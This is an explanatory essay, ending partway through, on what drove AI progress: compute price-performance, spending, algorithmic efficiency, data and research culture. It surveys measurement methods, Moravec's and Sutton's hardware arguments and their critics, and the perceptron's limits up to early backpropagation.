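# What drove progress in artificial intelligence: hardware, algorithms, data and research culture

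## Four proposed causes of AI progress and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, recognising objects in photographs or translating between languages. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, with bursts of progress separated by setbacks. Historians and AI researchers disagree about what caused the progress. They propose four main causes: faster and cheaper hardware, better algorithms, larger and better datasets, and research culture. Research culture means the funding, institutions, tests, incentives and shared beliefs that determine which ideas people pursue. The hardware explanation is the best known, largely because of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

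OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns to predict text), in March 2023. An engineer might credit its abilities to the chips it was trained on. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the machines used to train it cost about $800 million to buy. A computer scientist might instead credit the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Neural networks are programs made of simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from examples. GPT-4 also learned from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. OpenAI's leaders and investors had to commit the money before anyone knew how good the model would be.

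An input's share of development cost does not measure how much it contributed to progress. For GPT-4 and three other large models, Cottier and colleagues estimated that computing hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Energy was a small part of the cost, but nobody could have trained GPT-4 without electricity.

### What each cause covers

Compute is the amount of calculation that a program uses in training or running. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Hardware progress, strictly defined, is a rise in price-performance, the amount of calculation per dollar of hardware. The research institute Epoch AI estimates price-performance by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the amount spent on them, and finds growth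 of about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Raw speed has risen faster than price-performance because newer chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. Epoch AI takes peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower by amounts that depend on memory, networking and software. Price-performance also doesn't measure how many chips people buy.

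Algorithms are the methods: the design of a network, the procedure that adjusts its connections, and the way its builders divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training examples. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute because the method is better. This definition misses much of the progress in methods. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that analysts can measure savings only after somebody has first reached a level of performance, and that the largest savings may come before then. They roughly guess that simply enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing program, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, add that much work on methods saves no compute but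 stops very large training runs from breaking down, which lets researchers use compute that would otherwise have been useless to them.

Data means the examples from which a program learns, and both their number and their quality matter. Counting the examples measures neither their quality nor the work that went into making them. In distillation, for instance, researchers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A newsletter post from Epoch AI describes DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3% of its training compute. An analyst who counts only the small model's compute will record an efficiency gain of thirty times or more, even though training the large model also took compute.

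Research culture is the hardest of the four to measure. Hernandez and Brown name only compute, data and algorithms as the factors that drive AI, then suggest money as another way of looking at the same progress, since money is what senior decision-makers control. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Shared beliefs and good tests have no comparable unit. Funders and institutions improve AI only through chips, methods and datasets, so adding culture to a calculation as a fourth factor would count some of the same gains twice. The hardware trend also depends on people. Hernandez and Brown cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

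### Price-performance and spending

Training compute grows because laboratories get more calculation for each dollar and because they spend more dollars, though people often treat the growth as hardware progress alone. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Most of the increase in compute came from spending. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2, close to the observed growth, but the series cover different years, so the match is only weak support for this breakdown.

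Extra spending can take several forms. In a separate analysis of large training runs since 2018, Epoch AI finds that hardware speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. Hernandez and Brown note that money determines how many chips a team can afford, but how many it can usefully run in parallel on one problem is a scientific question. A larger budget therefore needs better methods to produce a larger training run.

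### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

To compare methods with machines, researchers convert improvements in method into compute. The conversion rate is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation in four steps:

1. Train a model without the improvement, using compute C, and record its performance.
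2. Train a model with the improvement, also using C, and record its higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the unimproved model would need five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5. The gain depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests. The result also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate that choosing an easy or a hard target could change one published rate of progress about tenfold. An early method can reach an easy target with more compute alone, so better methods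 appear to contribute little, but it might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard one.

With a gain in hand, researchers define effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × actual compute

Hernandez and Brown applied this to the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in actual compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured in image recognition over the same years, which gave 7.5 million. By their definition, a team in 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times as much compute to match the 2018 results with its existing methods. They call the estimate speculative and think 25 is probably too low for the field as a whole.

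### Dividing the credit

Suppose compute grows 100-fold and efficiency tenfold, so that effective compute grows 1,000-fold. Using subtraction to work out how much of the increase is due to compute gives an absurd answer, because the result depends on which factor grows first. If compute grows first, it raises the total from 1 to 100 and efficiency adds the other 900, so compute contributes about 10% of the increase. If efficiency grows first, it raises the total from 1 to 10 and compute adds the other 990, so compute contributes about 99%.

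Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithms of 100 and 10 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, the logarithm of 1,000. Compute therefore gets two thirds of the credit and efficiency one third, regardless of which came first.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to Hernandez and Brown's estimate. It splits the 300,000-fold growth in compute on the assumption that, for six years, price-performance doubled every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law.

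| Factor, 2012–2018 | Growth | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 8× | 0.90 | 13% |
| Spending and use of more chips at once | 37,500× | 4.57 | 67% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 25× | 1.40 | 20% |
| Effective compute | 7.5 million× | 6.88 | 100% |

In this table, compute as a whole accounts for 80% of the progress, but hardware in the strict sense accounts for less than algorithms do. Two readers could disagree about whether hardware drove progress simply because one counts spending as hardware.

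A deeper objection to such shares is that some factors work only together. For example, an old method might score 50 on some test. A new method also scores 50 on the same computer, which is too slow to exploit it. The old method still scores 50 on a computer 100 times faster, because it has already reached its limit. The new method on the faster computer scores 90. Removing either the new method or the faster computer eliminates the whole 40-point gain, so each could be credited with all of it, for a total of 200%. The logarithmic formula cannot divide the gain, since no amount of compute would bring the old method to 90.

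Erdil and Besiroglu address this problem with Shapley values, a technique from game theory in which the analyst introduces the factors in every possible order and averages what each one adds. In the invented case, each factor adds nothing when it comes first and 40 points when it comes second, so each gets 20. This is a fair way to share a prize, but it doesn't explain the history, because the split would be the same whether the world had waited twenty years for the method or for the computer.

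Economists call factors complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. *Technology and Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports the economist Richard Nelson's argument that when skills, equipment and technology are complements, it makes little sense to divide the credit for economic growth among them. Biologists have had a similar argument over analysis of variance, a statistical technique many of them use to rank causes by strength. Northcott considers it ill-suited to that purpose.

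Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy shrank a modern image-recognition transformer to the compute budget of a 1989 neural network and found that it performed poorly. Partly for this reason, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), rather than a single number. The new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) rises with C, the new method is a scale-dependent improvement, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress appears only when more compute is used.

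### Conditions, bottlenecks and choices

Arguments about AI history often confuse three roles that a cause can play. One is a necessary condition, without which the advance would not have happened. Electricity is a necessary condition for advances in AI, as are many other things. Showing that an advance needed fast chips therefore does not show that fast chips explain it.

A bottleneck is the last missing condition for an advance, so its removal determines when the advance happens. To show that hardware was the bottleneck, a historian has to show that a workable method, adequate data and willing researchers were already there. The Epoch AI newsletter post gives a plausible recent example. Training models to reason at length would probably have been a waste of effort on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's system of 2019, but became valuable once models were much larger. Researchers could have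 had the idea earlier, but they would have needed larger models to show that it worked.

Other causes determine which of several possible paths a field takes. If two methods look workable and a funding agency pays for one, its decision explains why the field pursued that method, but doesn't show whether the neglected one would have done as well or better. Claims about research culture are often of this kind. They need not conflict with claims about hardware, since cheap computing may determine when an advance becomes possible, and funders and referees may determine who attempts it and by what method.

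### Three kinds of evidence

Archival history draws on grant records, reports, correspondence, interviews and the original papers. It is the best source for dates and choices because it can show what people knew, what they wanted to try and who refused to fund it. Its main weakness is that historians cannot test what would have happened if one decision had been different. The witnesses also have their own interests. Hernandez and Brown warn that the inventors of a method have an incentive to stress its novelty, and a historian who relies on their papers may overrate ideas and underrate hardware.

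Experiments can supply some of the missing comparisons. Researchers run old programs on new computers, or new programs on old computers, and measure how much of the improvement remains. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise one such experiment by Koch and colleagues (2022) on linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best plan within fixed limits. Over about twenty years, computers became 20 times faster, while the programs improved ninefold on ordinary problems and about 50-fold on problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 58% of the improvement on ordinary problems and 43% on the whole-number problems. Patel and Han use a similar design for data, training old and new kinds of model on old and new collections of text.

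The main weakness of these experiments is that methods and machines develop together, so a program tested outside its own period may perform badly because it hasn't been adjusted. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the schedule that sets the size of each correction to the network during training often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final performance. Parts of a method also depend on each other. When Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements to language models one at a time and multiplied the results, they predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

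Statistical decomposition needs no old machines. Analysts collect published results from many models, with the date, size and score of each, and fit an equation to them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula for a language model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the year of publication, which treats a later model as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. They use the growth rate that best fits the results as their estimate of algorithmic progress.

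The equation's weakness is that its yearly growth rate includes everything that improved over time other than model size and the amount of text, so it also includes better text. For this reason, Beren Millidge objects in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* to calling the progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit can attribute the effect of methods to compute, or the reverse. The Epoch AI newsletter post reports a calculation by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Across the published estimates for the initial training of language models, the error bars range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

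## The argument that cheaper computing drove each advance

The hardware explanation of AI progress goes back at least to Moravec (1976), then a Stanford graduate student trying to make robots see. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, he argued that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system, and that this was one reason for the field's disappointing progress. He compared the problem to flight. An aircraft with a weak engine barely flies, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can then improve the wings by experiment. He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but had machines too slow to run them, so they looked for methods that needed less computing power, which might not exist. In his view, they ignored the shortage partly because they feared that AI would look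 impractical and lose funding. He also blamed leading figures who saw AI as similar to theoretical physics and thought the laws of intelligence had to be found first.

His adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy's computer files contain *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a critique of Moravec's essay that McCarthy presumably wrote. The critique expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, but grants that the shortest route might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

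He also used Moravec's figures to propose a test. By those figures, the laboratory's PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to perform one simple operation on a million-point picture, and human vision used about 1,000 such operations in succession. Processing one picture would therefore take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer machine could do it in about nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could demonstrate it by letting the program run that long. This is a good objection to the claim that researchers already had the solutions, but a weaker one to Moravec's other claim, that fast machines help researchers find solutions by trying many. At nine hours a picture, testing 1,000 versions of a program on a single picture would take about a year.

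### Estimating the brain's power from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the argument its best-known form. To compare nerve tissue with computers he chose the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do similar work. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A computer that matched the retina would therefore need:

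1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS)

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain.

That last multiplication is the weakest step. The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 1 million MIPS. Moravec compared volumes instead because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina and, he supposed, do more work. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually specialised. He got 10 billion MIPS by counting the signals that pass between groups of cells in the brain's cortex. The lowest and highest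 of these estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, which would move a forecast by about 13 years if computers doubled in power every year, or 27 if they doubled every two. The choice of estimate matters less for explaining the past, since even the lowest is a million times the speed of the machines that AI researchers used for decades.

Moravec's 1976 forecast, that a million dollars would buy enough power within ten years, was wrong by more than a decade. His 1998 forecast, that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions a second) before 2030 at a price of around $1,000, has so far been much more accurate. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, a measure that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. For 8-bit arithmetic, $1,000 therefore bought about 1.8 × 10^14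 operations a second. This comparison favors Moravec because it uses peak speeds, leaves out the rest of the computer and counts simple arithmetic steps as full instructions.

His estimate covers only the power needed to run a finished program with a brain's abilities. Training such a program can take far more computation. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute of any notable model, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. A machine performing 10^14 operations a second would need about 300,000 years to finish them.

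### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec argues that AI made little progress for thirty years because the computers it ran on barely improved. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while AI programs continued to run at about 1 MIPS. The table shows the machines he lists for each period.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
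|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 or PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990 the computing power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Moravec's main exception is chess, where computer companies lent their fastest machines for the publicity and programs improved throughout the slow decades.

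The same figures are evidence against the view that cheaper computing drives AI by itself. The price of 1 MIPS fell about a thousandfold, but AI researchers used the gain to buy cheaper machines, and more of them, instead of faster ones. Moravec blames the decline of military funding around 1970, the growing number of research groups that shared modest budgets, and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. If he is right, these parts of research culture kept researchers on slow machines, which held back their programs.

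In the same commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical AI researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any of them. If the typical computer mattered, funders could have sped up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If the fastest mattered, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had a fast computer, and Hanson thought that some had used the Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors. Moravec replied that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

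Moravec conceded more on the number of researchers. In a simple model, he imagined 1,000 researchers whose computers become powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and give them supercomputers, they have enough computing power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Human experimentation is therefore a second input, and the model does not specify how much of it can replace a given amount of computing.

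Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these seemed limited by computing power, and had instead chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Progress might therefore follow hardware in vision but not in common-sense reasoning. Moravec answered that human intuition needs enormous amounts of both computing power and accumulated knowledge, which makes data a cause alongside hardware.

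### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Sutton (2019) made a broader argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. He is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward. His premise is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so researchers get massively more of it in slightly more time than a typical project takes. He calls this a generalisation of Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and people now usually quote a doubling time of two years. Sutton's argument depends instead on a dollar buying ever more computation. That could stay true even if transistor counts grew more slowly, and it could fail if chipmakers raised prices as fast as chips improved.

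He then makes four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI programs.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation, through search and learning.

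Search means examining many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves. Learning means adjusting a program from examples or experience. Sutton gives two reasons why built-in knowledge hinders both. Researchers who spend time building in knowledge have less time to work on search and learning, and the added knowledge complicates programs in ways that make it harder for them to use more compute.

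Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, deep search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, starting with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton doesn't discuss any large search or learning project that failed, so his examples show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

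Sutton claims that methods able to exploit more compute won in these fields, and he advises researchers to work on such methods and stop building human discoveries into programs. A reader can accept the historical claim or the advice without the other. The advice follows from the history only if compute keeps growing and the researcher has time to wait. An engineer who has to deliver a speech recogniser next year could agree with Sutton's history and still build in knowledge of speech sounds, since Sutton's second observation is that this works in the short term.

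The history also doesn't show that cheaper computing was the only cause. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and somebody had to invent the versions that improve with more compute. Sutton acknowledges this when he writes that, besides the extra computing power, "a means was found to put it to good use". The gains from the methods he praises depend on scale, so they can't be credited to the hardware or the method alone.

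### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that learning systems move human work elsewhere without removing it. Image-recognition networks use convolution, which applies the same small detectors across the whole picture so that the network can recognise an object wherever it appears. People built convolution into these networks, and Brooks thought that making a network learn it would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and collect and label its training images, and Brooks regards the labels as built-in knowledge too. He wanted to compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. Self-driving cars at the time used about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain uses 20.

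Sutton's defenders can accept much of this. Sutton mentions convolution himself, and argues that modern vision systems keep little else of what earlier researchers built in. Google's Vision Transformer of 2020 went further in his direction by dropping most of the convolutional structure, though it needed far more training data to do well. Brooks's point about labels is harder to answer, because a labelled image collection contains a great deal of human judgement, and falling hardware prices do not explain why anyone made it.

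The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen objects to Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Because the claim gives no date, no number of failures can disprove it, and it is little help to someone choosing a method for the next five years. Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, combined its search with about 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them based on expert knowledge. Defenders of Sutton's claim can cite AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone two decades later, but Nielsen guesses that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997.

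He also thinks Sutton's choice of problems is too narrow. Human mathematical insight has brought far greater gains than Moore's law in factoring large whole numbers. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that Sutton's lesson applies mainly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That fits Sutton's examples, since nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face or judging a Go position.

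*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker argues that neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Ordinary processors handle instructions one at a time and fetch data through a single channel to memory, while neural networks depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, which is much faster when many simple operations run at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies developed for video games and film, could do this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A paper published a year later reported that two such cores and four GPUs could do the same task. A general fall in the price of computing could not produce a saving that large in one year.

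If Hooker is right, the design of hardware matters as well as its price, and the methods Sutton favours may be succeeding partly because companies now build chips for them. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that neural-network researchers use. Sutton's defenders can reply that nobody designed the early GPUs for neural networks, so the networks' first big successes did not depend on favourable chip design. That reply is weaker now that companies design chips for neural networks. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

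### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, the University of Toronto's 2012 image-recognition network, took 4.7 × 10^17 operations to train. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, is 2 billion times as high. Doubling every two years over those fourteen years would have given a 128-fold increase. The trend in the most recent years is uncertain, because about half of the notable models have no compute figure and many of the missing ones are the newest leading models.

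Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending. In its newer figures for leading language models, cheaper computing accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and spending accounts for the rest. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of growth since 2018 attributes about 27% to faster chips, 41% to using more of them and 33% to longer training runs. Training runs may soon stop getting longer, because Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and that leading models will reach that limit around 2027.

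These figures weaken an argument that rests on Moore's law. Brooks warned in 2019 that progress on single chips was slowing, and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. He was right about the companies, as the seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But total compute kept growing quickly because those companies bought more chips. Sutton's advice to favour methods that can use more compute has therefore held up better than his explanation of where the compute would come from. Most of it came from spending, which depended on what investors and executives believed about AI. Spending also has different limits from chip technology, since no company can raise its budget 3.5-fold a year for long.

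Falling prices were still necessary. Matching the peak performance of $1 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300s would take about $37 billion worth of its P100s from 2016. But the price of computing does not predict how much compute AI researchers use. In the slow decades Moravec described, prices fell but AI programs got almost no more computing power. In the 1990s, computing power per program rose roughly as fast as prices fell, and since 2010 training compute has grown much faster than prices have fallen.

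### What would support the hardware argument

A historian who credits an advance to hardware has to show that computing power was the bottleneck. Crediting cheaper hardware also requires showing that the added power came from falling prices rather than from a sponsor spending more. A historian who blames a setback on hardware needs evidence that faster machines would have prevented it. The table lists a finding that would support the hardware argument in each of the eight cases.

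| Case | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Neural networks after the perceptron, a simple network of the 1950s | Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers and lacked only the speed to do it |
| The funding cuts of 1966 to 1974 | The projects that disappointed funders would have succeeded on faster machines |
| Expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules | They failed because they ran too slowly, and not because the rules were expensive to collect and update |
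| Chess and logic solvers | Old programs show most of the improvement when they run on new machines |
| Speech recognition and translation | Errors fall on faster machines when the methods and training data stay the same |
| Image recognition in 2012 | An older network comes close to the 2012 result on GPUs without a larger collection of labelled images |
| Language models from 2017 to 2025 | Designs from before the transformer match it when they get the same increase in compute |
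| Frontier laboratories since 2024 | Laboratories with more compute pull ahead of rivals with equally good methods and data |

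## Why neural networks lost ground after the perceptron

In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed the perceptron, a neural network that learned to sort pictures into categories. Its best-known critics, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, estimated that perhaps a hundred groups went on to experiment with it. By 1970 most of the leading American groups had given up. The main AI laboratories were working on symbolic AI, programs that manipulate explicit symbols by written rules. Slow hardware can explain the decline of neural network research only if researchers already knew how to train better networks but lacked computers fast enough to do it.

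### How the perceptron worked

An output unit in a perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The x's are the inputs (1 for on, 0 for off), the w's are the weights and θ is the threshold. To train the unit, the experimenter shows it an example, compares its output with the correct one and adjusts each weight:

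new weight = old weight + η × (correct output − actual output) × input

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the correction. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the rule raises the weights on the active inputs. If it fires when it shouldn't, the rule lowers them. Olazaran (1991) recounts in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that Rosenblatt proved this procedure will find a solution in finite time if some set of weights solves the task. The theorem does not cover tasks that no set of weights can solve.

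Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Fixed and largely random wiring linked the sensors to the association units, each of which received up to 40 connections. Only the connections from the association units to the output units changed during training, and a motor turned a variable resistor to set each weight. The machine filled a room, and one with many thousands of weights would have been impractically large.

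The Mark I could learn to distinguish simple shapes, such as triangles and squares, if examples of the same shape fell on nearly the same part of the grid. After learning to recognise a square on the left, it could not recognise one on the right. In an even simpler demonstration, an IBM 704, a five-ton general-purpose computer, learned in 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, according to *A brief history of AI* (Toosi, Bottino and colleagues, 2021).

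The publicity was far more ambitious. After a Navy press announcement in 1958, an Oklahoma newspaper ran a headline about a "Frankenstein Monster" and a robot that thinks. Rosenblatt complained that the press behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had made large promises himself. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, an online history, quotes him as saying perceptrons might be "fired to the planets as mechanical space explorers".

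Rosenblatt's 1962 book was more sober and listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network and how to separate a figure from its background. He hoped simulations would help with the training problem but thought it needed a theoretical solution. This counts against the hardware explanation, because Rosenblatt had the most to gain from a faster machine and still didn't think more speed would be enough.

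### What a single layer cannot compute

"Exclusive or" is the simplest task that defeats a single layer of weights. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 when both or neither are. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

| Inputs | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
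| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ, and so is w₁ + w₂. But the fourth requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than θ. No weights can satisfy all four, so longer training or a faster machine would not help.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the direct connections and an output threshold of 0.5, a single active input produces a total of 1, and the output fires. Two active inputs produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the output does not fire. Researchers knew this years before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins wrote that networks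 with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

Minsky and Papert's theorems went further, because they covered perceptrons that already had a layer of fixed association units. An association unit connected to both inputs makes exclusive or easy, so Minsky and Papert asked how many points of the picture at least one unit must take as input for the perceptron to do a given task. For parity (deciding whether the number of lit points is odd or even), at least one unit must take in every point. For connectedness (deciding whether the lit points form a single piece), the number grows without limit as the picture gets larger, and on a 100-by-100 grid it is many hundreds. A perceptron therefore could not do these tasks by combining small, local pieces of evidence, as it was supposed to.

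They also proved that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is connected if each association unit takes input from only a small circle of the picture. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends separates them again. The original figure must give a total below the threshold, and each change on its own must raise the total to the threshold or above. No association unit takes input from both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up, and making both raises the total higher still. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected when it isn't, which is the same contradiction as in exclusive or.

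Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program could solve both problems easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. That is a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a poor reason for an engineer to choose it as a method.

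Block's other, stronger reply was that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as a first step, and that Minsky and Papert had proved almost nothing about networks with several trainable layers. Their book gave only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for those networks. They called the matter an important research problem and acknowledged that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem.

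### The missing algorithm

An output unit's error is easy to calculate because the experimenter knows the correct output, but nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit should do. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent years on this problem and failed. So did the group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), whose leader, Charles Rosen, later called it the most critical problem they faced. Rosenblatt had suggested sending errors backwards through the network, and used the term "back-propagating", but he had no theory of how well this would work.

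Backpropagation, the method that eventually succeeded, requires a change to the units themselves. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change in a weight usually changes nothing and gives no clue about which way to adjust it. Replacing the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve gives the output a slope everywhere. For a network with one hidden layer, each round of training then has four steps:

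1. Show the network an example and calculate the output of every unit.
2. Give each output unit an error signal: the correct output minus the actual output, multiplied by the slope of the unit's curve at that point.
3. Give each hidden unit an error signal too: multiply each output unit's signal by the weight connecting the two units, add the results, and multiply by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve.
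4. Change each weight by η × the error signal of the unit it leads to × the input it carries.

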